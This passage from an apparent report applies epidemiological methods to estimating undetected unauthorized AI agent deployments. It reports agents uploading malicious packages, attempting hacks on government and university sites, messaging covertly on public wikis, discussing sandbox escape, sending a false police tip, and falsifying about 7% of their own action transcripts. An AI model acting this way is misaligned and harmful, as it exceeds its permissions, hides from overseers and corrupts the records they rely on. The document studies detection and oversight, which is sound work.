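Hundreds of the packages had a publicly visible clue, "oai", in their names. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, lists one of them as malicious from 7 July, 66 days before Kitts and colleagues published their findings. They credit Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, the volunteer who had already found other sites, with first noticing that agents had probably uploaded packages there.

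This is under-reporting through misdiagnosis, as when a hospital reports a cluster of a new pneumonia as ordinary pneumonia. Security databases may hold more AI incidents filed as spam, fraud or malware. An authority could find some of them by reclassifying old records, without any new detector.

Reports of the attack's size also differ. RubyGems removed more than 500 malicious packages, and Kitts and colleagues attribute over 2,000 to the agents on 11 and 12 May. *Inside the RubyGems Supply Chain Attack* refers to tens of thousands of packages from thousands of accounts. Some of the difference may come from counting packages that the agents did not write.

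### Tracing outward from the wiki

The outside searchers mostly used what was found on one site to find others. Within hours of the wiki report, Wiedermann-Möller gave its data to his own AI agent and told it to look elsewhere for the same names and phrases. In the Reuters article *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the work of six investigators or groups. Many matched text from the wiki to identical text posted elsewhere around the same time. Others matched usernames or looked for activity aimed at the same obscure questions, such as cancer prevalence in Iowa.

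Most of the sites found were small and obscure. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes a chemistry wiki, set up by a high school teacher in 2008, where agents made close to 30 edits between May and July. On some simple text-sharing sites, agents had exchanged more than 100 messages about the Iowa question. Public visit statistics on a Vanderbilt University page showed that agents had requested a single campus address tens of thousands of times.

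This method closely resembles contact tracing. A tracer starts with a known patient, called the index case, asks whom the patient has met, tests those people, and does the same for anyone infected. Here the wiki was the index case, and its names, phrases and questions served as the list of contacts. Each new site could supply more names to search for.

A contact tracer has a list of people and can report that, say, 8 of 40 contacts tested positive. The web searchers had no list of all the sites where the agents might have posted, so they could report only the positives. Contact tracers can also identify the source of infection in most cases, because patients can say where they have been. The searchers had to infer a link from similar text. A match is weaker evidence if the text appeared after 4 September, because from then on anyone could have copied the agents' names from the published data.

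Both methods can find only cases connected to one already known. These searches would have missed a second swarm with different names and questions, no matter how many volunteers joined.

Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI counted 18 previously undisclosed sites, the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff at least 10, and the group behind the wiki report 23. Sydney Von Arx, a member of that group, said, "We have no idea how much is out there." The overlap between such lists may be more informative than any of the totals, because it can be used to estimate how many sites none of the searchers found.

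### Going back through stored records

In 1977, investigators identified the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. They then tested stored blood from earlier unexplained outbreaks and found that the bacterium had been infecting people since at least 1965. Researchers searched urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt in a similar way. The services had kept records and the researchers now knew what to look for, so nobody had to detect the agents while they were active.

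Cable and colleagues published tens of thousands of queries that agents had apparently made through urlquery.net. The earliest query they treat as strong evidence was an attempt on 6 March to retrieve Thai drug-enforcement statistics. Thousands of requests from mid-April onward used the same technique, and many were for data that the wiki agents also sought. This activity collapsed on the same day as the activity on the wiki. The records also contained three minor and apparently unsuccessful hacking attempts, against the University of New Mexico's digital library, the statistics site Data USA and an Australian government health agency. The most recent activity was on 16 September, a week before publication.

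The Arquivo.pt records show agents making more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. Cable and colleagues told the department on 25 September, 100 days later, and the department said it had observed no effect on its services. Operators of an unharmed site have little reason to investigate, so detection that relies on victims to raise the alarm is likely to miss cases like this one.

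Developers can also search their own stored records, which are much richer because they include the model's reasoning and instructions. Anthropic found the case it disclosed on 9 October through such a review. In a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms.

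An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police. The tip was marked as spam and went no further, and nothing about it would have identified the sender as an AI system. Without Anthropic's review, the incident would probably have stayed unknown. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticized the company for taking two months to report it. Human Resources Director's *AI agent sent malicious files to real people during safety test* (2026) reported in August that the UK AI Security Institute had likewise disclosed an incident from its own testing, in which an agent sent malicious files to real people.

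Gaps and errors in stored records limit what a review can find. METR's investigators worked from about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from their data. In roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, the agents had falsified some of the record of their own actions. All the falsification they saw was small in scale, but an authority should still compare an agent's transcript with an independent record, such as a network log, when it has one. There was also too much material for people to read, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

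### What counts as found by chance

Whether outsiders found these cases by chance depends on what "chance" means. Here, a case counts as found by chance if the person who first recognized an AI agent at work was neither searching for unauthorized activity nor responding to a monitor meant to detect it. Doctors call the equivalent an incidental finding, such as a tumor that shows up on an X-ray taken for a broken rib.

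The definition depends on how a case was found, regardless of whether the finder was an outsider. The method matters for estimating how many cases remain. Researchers can measure the chance that a search or monitor will find a case by repeating it or testing it on planted examples. They can't do this for incidental findings, because nobody knows how many people could have come across the case but didn't.

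By this definition, few of the cases in the table were found by chance. Hugging Face was monitoring for intrusions. The volunteers who traced other sites and the researchers who went through urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt were searching deliberately, and Anthropic was reviewing its own tests. The wiki's administrator was removing unwanted pages, which is a form of monitoring, though not one designed to recognize AI agents.

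Luck still had a large effect, because so many later finds depended on the wiki. The site was 25 years old and almost abandoned, with about 20 edits in the previous decade. Suppose, with invented figures, that outsiders had a 30% chance of discovering it, and that its data would then give them a 60% chance of finding each of 20 connected sites. They would find nothing 70% of the time and about 13 sites, including the wiki, the other 30%. The true number of sites is 21 in both cases, so the difference between a count of zero and a count of 13 would come only from whether outsiders discovered the wiki.

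An authority should therefore want several independent starting points. Ten searchers who all begin with the same wiki will share its blind spots.

### The agents that searchers can find

The known agents mostly wrote in public, often identified themselves, and used sites that keep old records. Searches that start from names and phrases will rarely find agents without these traits.

The names agents used were unusually helpful in finding these cases. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* counts 3,700 distinct names that agents gave themselves on the German wiki over six weeks. One agent can use several names, so this is not a count of agents. On the Department of Education's site, however, only a little over 10,000 of the more than 200,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". A search for that tag alone would have found the incident but missed about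 95% of the requests. If a smaller group of agents had never used the tag, the same search would have missed the group entirely.

What investigators can find also depends on the records a site keeps. The German wiki saves every edit longer than 64 characters, so the researchers could reconstruct most of the pages that its administrator had deleted. Another site the agents used saves only edits longer than 100 characters, and some deleted pages cannot be recovered. Urlquery.net also allows private scans, which outsiders cannot see. For *Rogue Agents Investigation*, Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) searched public data for 48 hours and found that agents had probed a wider set of websites, including those of the International Energy Agency and the Mayo Clinic. Some of the agents' methods had left records erased or inaccessible, so the team could not rule out that agents had accessed sensitive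 data.

Doctors see a related bias in new diseases. The first patients they describe tend to be the sickest, because people with mild symptoms stay at home, so the disease looks deadlier than it is. The known AI agents are probably the most conspicuous ones, so they may be more careless than unauthorized agents in general. This bias would matter less if few agents could hide, and METR found in early 2026 that agents were weak at stealth. But this series of cases can't show how many agents can hide, since an agent that hid well would not be in it.

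The bias also affects which companies appear in the table. Nearly all the outside searches looked for traces of agents linked to OpenAI, so they were bound to find mostly OpenAI's agents. This makes the table poor evidence that OpenAI's agents misbehave more often than other developers' agents. Anthropic appears because it reviewed its own tests and published the result. A company that didn't review its tests or publish results would look better than OpenAI and Anthropic.

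Every case in the table also involves overreaching agents, and none involves a stolen model, a stolen account or an internal rogue deployment of the kind METR worries about. People running a stolen model have no reason to post their test answers on a public wiki, so these searches are almost no help in estimating how common such cases are.

### Confirmed and inferred operators

OpenAI has confirmed that its agents attacked Hugging Face and used the German wiki. It also acknowledged involvement after Australia's prime minister announced on 23 September that OpenAI agents had infiltrated several government websites. Cable and colleagues think those incidents probably overlap with the attempt on the health agency that they found in the urlquery.net records. Anthropic has confirmed the police tip. The remaining attributions are inferred, and the strength of the evidence for them varies considerably.

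The evidence linking the RubyGems packages to OpenAI is fairly strong. Kitts and colleagues ran some of the packages through an AI-text detector, which classified them as entirely AI-generated. This suggests that a model wrote them, but doesn't show which company's model it was. Fifteen packages listed "oai" as their author, though anyone could have entered that name. In *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Willison (2026) is most convinced by the fact that the packages fetched the same sort of files as the wiki agents and used similar tricks. This evidence became stronger when OpenAI confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

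According to *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said that the tasks were benign. *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 15 September that the company was investigating. A benign task does not settle whether the activity was authorized, since the wiki agents were also doing ordinary research.

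The evidence for the other message sites varies. Axios reported that volunteers had not yet traced most of the new sites to any company. Some investigators traced activity to addresses on Microsoft's Azure cloud service, which OpenAI sometimes uses, as do many other customers. Satter and Seetharaman reported in an update to their story that the University of Toronto, whose link-shortening service appeared on several lists, said OpenAI had contacted it about "possible activity". This gives some support to the searchers' claim, though OpenAI did not confirm it.

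The two government cases from Arquivo.pt should also be assessed separately. On the US Department of Education's site, 99.6% of the requests tagged "oai" matched a question in a public test of web research that Google had published. Any developer using that test could have sent those requests, so the link to OpenAI depends mainly on the tag. At Library and Archives Canada, 13 of 899 requests contained attempted attacks, but Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. The similar tactics and timing are enough to open an investigation.

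An authority would need to record the operator separately from the strength of the evidence. Under the criteria proposed earlier, the German wiki is a confirmed case, RubyGems seems to be a probable one, and the Canadian requests are a suspected one. If OpenAI searched its own logs for the RubyGems package names, it could raise that case to confirmed or rule itself out as the operator, which outsiders cannot do from public records.

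## Scaling up from reported cases

If we knew what fraction of cases are reported, we could estimate the total from the reported cases. Epidemiologists do this with the multiplier method, which combines all the levels of the surveillance pyramid into one step by dividing the number of reported cases by the probability that a true case is reported.

An audit can directly measure the probability that a case is reported. The authority collects cases from a source unconnected with its reporting system, then counts how many the system also recorded. Suppose an authority received 20 reports of unauthorized deployments last year, and auditors independently find 24 cases from the same year, 3 of which were among the reports. The estimated reporting probability is 3/24, or 12.5%, and the estimated total number of deployments is 20/0.125, or 160.

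That estimate is very uncertain. The standard exact method gives a 95% confidence interval for the reporting probability of about 2.7% to 32%, or a total of roughly 60 to 750. Most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of matches. If auditors had found 4 matches, the estimate would be 120, and if they had found 2, it would be 240. With no matches, the interval for the total would have no upper limit. An audit ten times as large, with 30 matches among 240 cases, would give the same estimate of 160 but an interval of about 115 to 230.

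Even these intervals do not account for chance variation in the number of reports. If the authority knew the probability was exactly 12.5%, 20 reports would still be compatible with about 100 to 250 cases. Enlarging an audit beyond a few hundred cases therefore does little to narrow the range. The reports must also be correct. If 5 of the 20 turn out to be authorized systems, the estimate falls to 120.

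The calculation assumes that people are as likely to report the audited cases as any others. If the auditors mostly find large, conspicuous deployments, which people report twice as often as the average case, the true reporting probability would be 6.25% and the true total 320. A larger audit with the same bias would narrow the interval but not correct the estimate.

### Where an audit sample could come from

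Developers and cloud companies hold the most useful records for an audit. Bollinger and colleagues note that many of the most revealing traces, such as internal API logs, are private. They rate the feasibility of detecting an AI system's unexpected outside connections or copies as low using public sources but high with a regulator's access.

With that access, an authority could draw customer accounts at random and investigate each one thoroughly, whether or not anyone had complained. This would be the cleanest design, but it would be expensive. If one account in 10,000 hosted an unauthorized deployment, auditors would have to investigate about 240,000 accounts to find 24. They could save effort by sampling suspicious accounts more heavily and giving more weight to any case found among the ordinary ones. But if they checked only one ordinary account in a thousand, a single case found there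 would count as a thousand and could dominate the estimate.

Searching stored public records, such as those of urlquery.net, takes much less work. But the people who searched those records used clues from the German wiki, so their finds were not independent of what the public already knew. Many of the finds may also share an operator. If one swarm visited 24 websites, they are closer to one audit case than to 24, because the swarm's operator might disclose all the activity or none of it.

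An audit list will usually be incomplete too, but this is acceptable if its cases are representative. Such an audit is the simplest form of capture-recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists.

### What is known about reporting rates

There seems to be no published audit of this kind for unauthorized AI deployments. The nearest figure is for workplaces. *Detecting Shadow AI* cites a security vendor's study of its own customers, in which security teams saw about a third of their organization's AI tools. This suggests a multiplier of about three. The vendor sells software for finding such tools, so it benefits from reporting a low share. But its software presumably misses some tools too, which would make the true multiplier larger. The paper also notes that 61% of employees in the University of Melbourne and KPMG survey had avoided revealing their use of AI.

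The best comparison between voluntary and mandatory records comes from self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the collision reports with the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news stories. The state counted as many as 22 collisions in a month, while the database never had more than 4 incidents.

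If the database had captured a steady share of the collisions, the two series would have tended to rise and fall together. Their correlation was only 0.123, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Shifting the database's series by two months, to allow for slow news coverage, raised the correlation to 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

The phases that Abraham and colleagues inferred from the two series agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is therefore (0.153 − 0.097)/(1 − 0.097), or 0.062, where 1 would be perfect agreement. (The paper counts 85 months of overlap, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, span only 74.)

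After the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, its collisions in the state's records dropped to almost zero. But the news-based count was somewhat higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a surge in press coverage. Anyone applying a fixed multiplier to the news-based count would have estimated that collisions were rising.

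The comparison has weaknesses. With so few incidents a month, chance would lower the correlation even if the database captured a steady share. The database also includes incidents outside California and some that were not collisions. Still, the comparison is good evidence against applying one multiplier to every month. Hidden deployments may well be harder to count than collisions, since a collision happens at a known place and involves a company that could lose its permit.

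### The rise at the Loss of Control Observatory

The Loss of Control Observatory avoids some of the problems of news-based databases by searching social media directly. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) describes its method. The observatory's software first collected 3.39 million posts from X that mentioned AI alongside words suggesting scheming or alarm and contained an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of these, leaving 183,420. A stronger model then scored the evidence in each remaining post from 0 to 9, and 895 scored at least 5. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

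The total depends heavily on the cutoff, because 516 of the 698 incidents scored exactly 5. A cutoff of 6 would have left 182. Many of the incidents also wouldn't count as unauthorized deployments. In one, a coding assistant falsely said that it had saved some files. An authority therefore couldn't use 698 as the number of reports in a multiplier calculation, even if it knew how often people post about such incidents.

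Shaffer Shane and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database had captured only a small fraction of their incidents, though they give no exact share. This comparison comes close to an audit of the database. Such an audit would probably overstate the database's completeness, because journalists also read X, and viral posts are more likely to reach the news.

The Observatory found 65 incidents between 12 October and 12 November 2025 and 319 between 9 February and 12 March 2026, a 4.9-fold increase. Statistical tests showed that chance was a very unlikely explanation, but they can't identify the cause. Like any raw count of incidents, this one depends partly on how much people use agents and how often they report misbehavior. If use had grown 2.5-fold and users had become twice as likely to notice misbehavior and post good evidence of it, the count would have risen fivefold with no change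 in how often agents misbehave. If only posting habits had changed, the count could have risen without any increase in actual incidents.

Shaffer Shane and colleagues checked whether people were simply complaining more. Negative posts about AI rose by a factor of 1.3, and posts that passed the first screening by 1.7, so a general increase in complaints can't account for most of the rise. But neither number measures how often someone who sees an agent misbehave posts a screenshot clear enough to score 5. That rate could have changed as developers learned what to look for. Agent use was also changing quickly, since several popular models and agent products came out during those five months. The researchers accept that wider use or different reporting habits could explain the increase. To separate these from a change in the models, they would need to know in how many interactions a model could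 have schemed but did not.

Later figures do not clearly continue the trend. Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news story, reports that the Observatory counted 158 incidents in June, 306 in July and 1,664 in 2026 by late August. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) covered the same findings. But the earlier paper had counted 319 incidents in the 32 days to 12 March, so the daily average was about 10.0 in February and March, 5.3 in June and 9.9 in July.

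July may still be the highest calendar month, because the earlier period spanned parts of two months. The Observatory may also have changed its method between the two periods. If the figures are comparable, the daily rate fell by about half from its winter level and then returned to it, which makes the doubling from June to July look much less alarming.

According to Eastern Eye, a British newspaper, software developers using AI at work posted most of the 2026 cases. The Observatory probably misses a larger share of incidents involving other users. A survey could measure this difference. Health authorities estimate unreported food poisoning by asking random households whether anyone has recently been ill and, if so, whether that person saw a doctor. Researchers could similarly ask a random sample of people who use AI agents whether an agent had disobeyed them in the past month and, if so,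 whether they had posted about it on X. The answers would supply a multiplier only for incidents that users notice.

### Choosing a denominator

Even a complete count would not show whether agents were behaving worse, because people keep using them more. For self-driving cars, California's mileage reports make it possible to calculate a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in the state, and the AI Incident Database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly count of incidents was roughly flat while the number per million miles drifted downward. The decline was not statistically significant, and the incidents came from several states while the miles came only from California. The data therefore don't establish that the cars became safer, but they illustrate how a count can stay flat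 while the rate falls.

A badly chosen denominator can be misleading. The OECD, which monitors AI incidents in the news, notes that such incidents seem to be getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share would fall if newspapers merely ran more stories about AI companies' profits. An authority needs a denominator that measures how much people use AI.

When researchers can't measure use directly, they sometimes rely on a proxy. For deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, Abraham and colleagues added up the "stars" that users of the code-sharing site GitHub had given to eight deepfake tools, halving the weight of each star every 24 months as the tool aged. After they adjusted for this proxy and for media attention, the number of incidents appeared to shift upward in March 2022, about a year before the raw count surged. That could be a useful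 early warning, but a star doesn't show that anyone ran the tool.

Different kinds of unauthorized deployment would need different denominators. For overreaching agents, the closest equivalent of miles driven is probably the hours that agents run, which developers could calculate from their logs. For stolen access, an API host could divide the number of stolen keys by the number of active keys. For models running on private hardware, sales of suitable processors would be a very rough denominator, because most buyers use them for something else.

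### Reports still to come

Counts for recent months are usually too low because some reports have not yet arrived. Statisticians correct for this with a technique called nowcasting, in which they estimate how long reports take to arrive and divide each recent count by the share that should have arrived so far.

Abraham and colleagues found an average delay of 170 days between a self-driving car incident and a report in the database. They described the delays with a log-normal curve, which allows for many short delays and a few very long ones. Under that curve, half of the reports arrive within about 17 days, 59% within 30 days, and 82% within 180 days. If, for example, the database had 10 reports of incidents that happened 30 days ago, the corrected count would be 10/0.59, or about 17.

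A similar correction for unauthorized deployments would be unstable because it would rest on only six cases. The median delay in the 2026 cases was 114 days, so a crude correction would double the count of deployments that began 114 days ago. The appropriate correction is probably larger because of right truncation.

Correcting for delay adds only the cases that people will eventually report, so the multiplier has to account for the cases they never report. Suppose that 12.5% of deployments ever lead to a report and that half of those reports arrive within 114 days. Ten reports about deployments that began 114 days ago would then imply 10/(0.125 × 0.5), or 160 deployments. If the authority's audit counted only the reports that had arrived by the day of the audit, the 12.5% already reflects some of the delay, and dividing by 0.5 would correct for that part twice.

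### Estimating from starts and lifetimes

In a steady state, an authority can also estimate the total without using reports, by multiplying incidence by average lifetime. To use invented figures, if two models escaped each month and ran for six months on average, 12 would be running at any time.

This calculation can be used to check the multiplier method. Two escapes a month make 24 a year, while the invented audit implied about 160 new cases a year, with a lower bound of 60. If both estimates described the same kind of deployment in the same country, at least one input would have to be wrong.

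The average lifetime is hard to estimate because a few long-lived deployments can dominate it. Suppose that nine in ten escaped models run for one month and the tenth runs for 51 months. The average is still six months and the steady total is still 12, but about ten of those 12 are long-lived. An authority that looked only at deployments shut down within a month would estimate an average lifetime of one month and a total of two.

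This example would also take more than four years to reach its steady state. One year after the first escape, only about four models would be running. AI systems and the defenses against them change so much in four years that the steady-state formula would rarely fit long-lived deployments. It is better suited to brief ones, such as those using stolen API keys that hosts cancel within days.

No publicly known case provides a starting rate or a lifetime for self-exfiltrated models. METR found that agents could not withstand a determined effort to shut them down, which suggests short lifetimes, but only for deployments that somebody has found. Developers could get a much better estimate for overreaching agents by measuring how often an agent exceeds its permission in a random sample of their logs and multiplying that rate by the total number of runs.

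### Back-calculation

Epidemiologists can sometimes use later events to reconstruct how the number of new cases changed over time. The statisticians Ron Brookmeyer and Mitchell Gail developed this method, called back-calculation, in the 1980s to estimate how many Americans had HIV. Most infected people had no symptoms and did not know they were infected, but health authorities had fairly good counts of cases of AIDS, the disease that HIV eventually causes. AIDS usually appeared many years after infection, so each year's diagnoses reflected infections from many earlier years.

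The expected number of diagnoses in year *t* is the sum of *I*(*s*) × *f*(*t* − *s*) over all years *s* up to *t*, where *I*(*s*) is the number of people infected in year *s* and *f* is the share of infections that lead to a diagnosis after a given number of years. Researchers knew the number of diagnoses and had estimated *f* from people whose date of infection was known, such as some recipients of infected blood, so they could solve for *I*. Subtracting the people already diagnosed from the total infected gave the number of diagnoses still to come.

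The arithmetic for AI would be the same. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an authority finds 20% of deployments in the month they start, 30% the next month and the other 50% the month after that. It finds 2 deployments in January, 7 in February and 17 in March. Assume that no deployments started before January.

| Month | Found | Of these, from earlier months | From the same month | Estimated starts |
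|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2/0.2 = 10 |
| February | 7 | 3 | 4 | 4/0.2 = 20 |
| March | 17 | 11 | 6 | 6/0.2 = 30 |

An estimated 60 deployments have started and the authority has found 26, so about 34 remain to be found. But the estimate for March, the latest month, is fragile, because one more find would raise it from 30 starts to 35. Estimates of HIV infections had the same weakness, because few recently infected people had been diagnosed. Brookmeyer and Gail's early work therefore gave a minimum size for the epidemic, based on people already infected.

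To use back-calculation for AI, an authority would need a late event that nearly every deployment reaches and that somebody records. Before effective treatment, most people with HIV eventually developed AIDS, and most of them saw a doctor. A deployment can run out of money, finish its task or stop when its server fails without anyone noticing it existed. If the authority in the example ever finds only half of all deployments, 120 have started rather than 60. Back-calculation alone cannot distinguish between these totals, because the same set of discovered deployments would fit either one.

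The authority would also need delays measured from known starting dates. Developers' logs could supply these for overreaching agents, and server logs might show when someone copied a set of stolen weights. The delays would have to stay stable, or the authority would have to know how they were changing. New drugs in the late 1980s postponed AIDS in people with HIV, so researchers who kept using the old delays would have estimated too few infections. Analysts would likewise underestimate deployments if agents became better at hiding. A better detector would produce a burst of finds, which analysts using the old delays would mistake for a burst of new deployments.

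### Creation and retirement

*Detecting Shadow AI* gives a simple model of how the number of unapproved tools in an organization changes from month to month. In the version without agents, each employee who uses unapproved tools acquires κ new ones a month. A share δ of the existing tools disappears each month because the organization finds and removes them or people stop using them. Once all *N* employees use unapproved tools, the total settles at κ*N*/δ.

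This is equivalent to multiplying incidence by average lifetime, because κ*N* tools appear each month and each lasts 1/δ months on average. In a hypothetical company with 1,000 employees, a κ of 0.05 means 50 new tools a month. If 5% of tools disappear each month, the average tool lasts 20 months and the total settles at 1,000.

Agents change the result because they can create tools, and some of those tools can create more. The paper replaces κ with a higher creation rate, ρ, and adds a term for new tools made by existing ones. If a share φ of the tools can create others, and each of these makes σ new tools a month, the total settles at ρ*N*/(δ − σφ), as long as δ is larger than σφ. If σφ is larger, tools multiply faster than they disappear and the total grows exponentially.

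In the paper's illustration, ρ is 0.5 and existing tools add 10% to the total each month. If 15% disappear each month, the total settles at 10 tools per employee, ten times the level without agents. If 12% disappear, it settles at 25, and if 11% disappear, at 50. When the disappearance rate is close to 10%, an error of one percentage point in that rate can double the estimate. If only 5% disappear, the total never settles and eventually grows by about 5% a month.

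These numbers are illustrative, and the paper does not claim that any organization has passed the threshold. According to the paper, there is no known measurement of σ, the rate at which tools create others without a person involved. The model also has no limit on growth, such as a computing budget or a shortage of useful tasks. Its total includes scripts and automations as well as agents, so it would be larger than the number of unauthorized deployments.

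The retirement rate also connects the number of finds to the number of tools that exist. Suppose the invented company has 1,000 tools, none of them self-multiplying. It finds none of them and loses 5% a month only because employees abandon them. It then starts finding and removing another 5% a month. Finds jump from zero to 50 in the first month, then decline toward 25 a month as the total falls toward 500. Someone who saw only the finds would think the problem began in the month when the number of tools started to fall.

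## Estimating the unseen from overlapping lists

Multipliers and back-calculation both need a number that nobody has measured for hidden deployments, such as the share that people find. Capture-recapture estimates that share from the overlap between two or more incomplete lists of found deployments. Biologists have used the method for over a century to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably included about a quarter of the fish in the lake.

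Epidemiologists use lists instead of catches. They compare hospital records with laboratory reports, and treat a person on both lists like a marked fish caught again. For rogue agents, each list could contain the websites that one team of searchers has found.

### Two lists

Let *N* be the unknown number of sites that agents used. One team finds *n*<sub>1</sub> of them, another finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* sites are on both lists. If the teams work independently, the first team should have found about the same share of the second team's sites, *m*/*n*<sub>2</sub>, as of all sites, *n*<sub>1</sub>/*N*. Setting these equal gives the Lincoln-Petersen estimate, *N* = *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*.

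In an invented example, one team finds 12 sites and the other 10, with 4 in common. The formula gives 12 × 10/4, or 30 sites. But it tends to overshoot when *m* is small, and it fails completely when *m* is zero. In 1951, the statistician Douglas Chapman published a version that corrects most of this bias:

*N* = (*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1)(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

For the two teams, this gives 13 × 11/5 − 1, or about 28 sites. Together they have seen 12 + 10 − 4 = 18 different sites, so about 10 remain unseen.

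The usual formula for the variance of Chapman's estimate is (*n*<sub>1</sub> + 1)(*n*<sub>2</sub> + 1)(*n*<sub>1</sub> − *m*)(*n*<sub>2</sub> − *m*)/[(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)]. Here the variance is about 46, so the standard error, its square root, is about 7. Adding and subtracting two standard errors gives a range of roughly 14 to 41, but the low end is impossible because the teams have already seen 18 sites. Calculating the interval on a logarithmic scale for the number of unseen sites avoids this problem and gives a range of about 21 to 51.

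More matches would narrow the interval. When each list covers only a small part of the population, the standard error with *m* matches is roughly 1/√*m* of the estimate, or about 20% with 25 matches and about 10% with 100.

### Three or more lists

With only two lists, there is no way to check whether they are independent. A third list allows a partial check. Suppose three teams, A, B and C, produce these invented results:

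| Found by | Number of sites |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 2 |
| A and B only | 6 |
| A and C only | 3 |
| B and C only | 2 |
| A only | 9 |
| B only | 6 |
| C only | 8 |
| No team | Unknown |

The teams have seen 36 sites. The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 60 if we compare A with C or B with C, but 40 if we compare A with B. Teams A and B share more sites than expected, perhaps because they started from the same wiki.

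A log-linear model can account for this. It expresses the logarithm of the expected number in each row as a sum of terms. Every row has a baseline term, μ, and one term for each team that found its sites. It can also have a term for each pair of those teams. The term for A and B measures how much more often they find the same sites than independent teams would. No team found the sites in the bottom row, so its only term is the baseline, and the expected number of unseen sites is *e*<sup>μ</sup>. If we include a pair term only for A and B, the model estimates 24 unseen sites and a total of 60. If we leave out all the pair terms, the estimated total is 51.

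Including all three pair terms again gives 24. That model has seven terms for seven known numbers, so no data are left to estimate an eighth term for all three teams. Analysts usually set this term to zero. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, explain that any such estimate requires an assumption linking the unseen cases to the seen ones, and that the data provide no information about whether that assumption is true.

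Small counts also make these models unstable. If one of the two sites found by all three teams were a mistake, the estimate from the model with all the pair terms would fall from 24 unseen sites to 12. The model with only the A and B term would give an estimate of 28.

When there are many lists, most combinations have no sites. In 1987 the statistician Anne Chao proposed a simpler formula that needs only the number of sites seen, *S*, the number on exactly one list, *f*<sub>1</sub>, and the number on exactly two, *f*<sub>2</sub>. The total, including unseen sites, is at least about *S* + *f*<sub>1</sub>²/(2*f*<sub>2</sub>). If searchers have seen 40 sites, 25 of them on one list and 6 on two (again invented), the lower bound is 40 + 625/12, or about 92.

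To see why the formula works, suppose each site appears on λ lists on average and the lists are independent. If there are many lists and each has a small chance of including any given site, the shares of sites on zero, one and two lists are about *e*<sup>−λ</sup>, λ*e*<sup>−λ</sup> and λ²*e*<sup>−λ</sup>/2. Squaring the share on one list and dividing by twice the share on two lists gives the share on none. If λ varies between sites, the result is smaller than the true unseen share, so the formula gives a lower bound. With only a few lists of similar size, the number added for unseen sites is slightly too large. Multiplying it by (*t* − 1)/*t*, where *t* is the number of lists, corrects this. With five lists, the bound in the example would fall from 92 to about 82.

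### Changing populations and mismatched records

Zander, Andrew and Armitage (2017), in *Collaborative and Privacy-Preserving Estimation of IP Address Space Utilisation*, list four common assumptions of capture-recapture: the population stays the same, each member has a consistent identifier on every list, the lists are independent, and every member is equally likely to be found. They say real data almost always violate the last two.

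A changing population usually makes the estimate too high. Suppose agents use 300 sites in June, then abandon half of them and move to 150 new ones by August. One team finds 120 of the June sites and another finds 100 of the August sites. Only about 20 sites will be on both lists, because half of the first team's sites are no longer in use. Chapman's formula gives about 580, although agents used 300 sites at any one time and 450 in all.

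Searchers who work from stored records can largely avoid this error. They could choose a fixed period, such as May and June 2026, and list every site that had agent activity then. The estimate would then apply to sites whose records had survived.

Matching errors can bias the estimate either way. In the example of 12 and 10 sites, missing one of the four true matches raises the estimate from 28 to 35, and adding one false match lowers it to 23. Chao's bound is even more sensitive. If searchers failed to match three of the six sites that were on two lists, they would count each of those three sites twice. The total would be 43 sites, 31 of them on one list and 3 on two, and the supposed lower bound would rise from 92 to 203.

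Websites are fairly easy to match by their addresses, though teams still need rules for what counts as one site. According to collusion.wiki, most of the activity on the German site prowiki.org took place on one of its sub-wikis, so one team might list the whole site and another only the sub-wiki. Deployments are much harder to match. Cable and colleagues found three hacking attempts and linked two of them to the wiki agents through shared targets, tactics and timing, but did not directly link the third, which targeted the University of New Mexico. If one list counted that attempt as a separate deployment and another counted it as part of the wiki deployment, analysts would miss a match.

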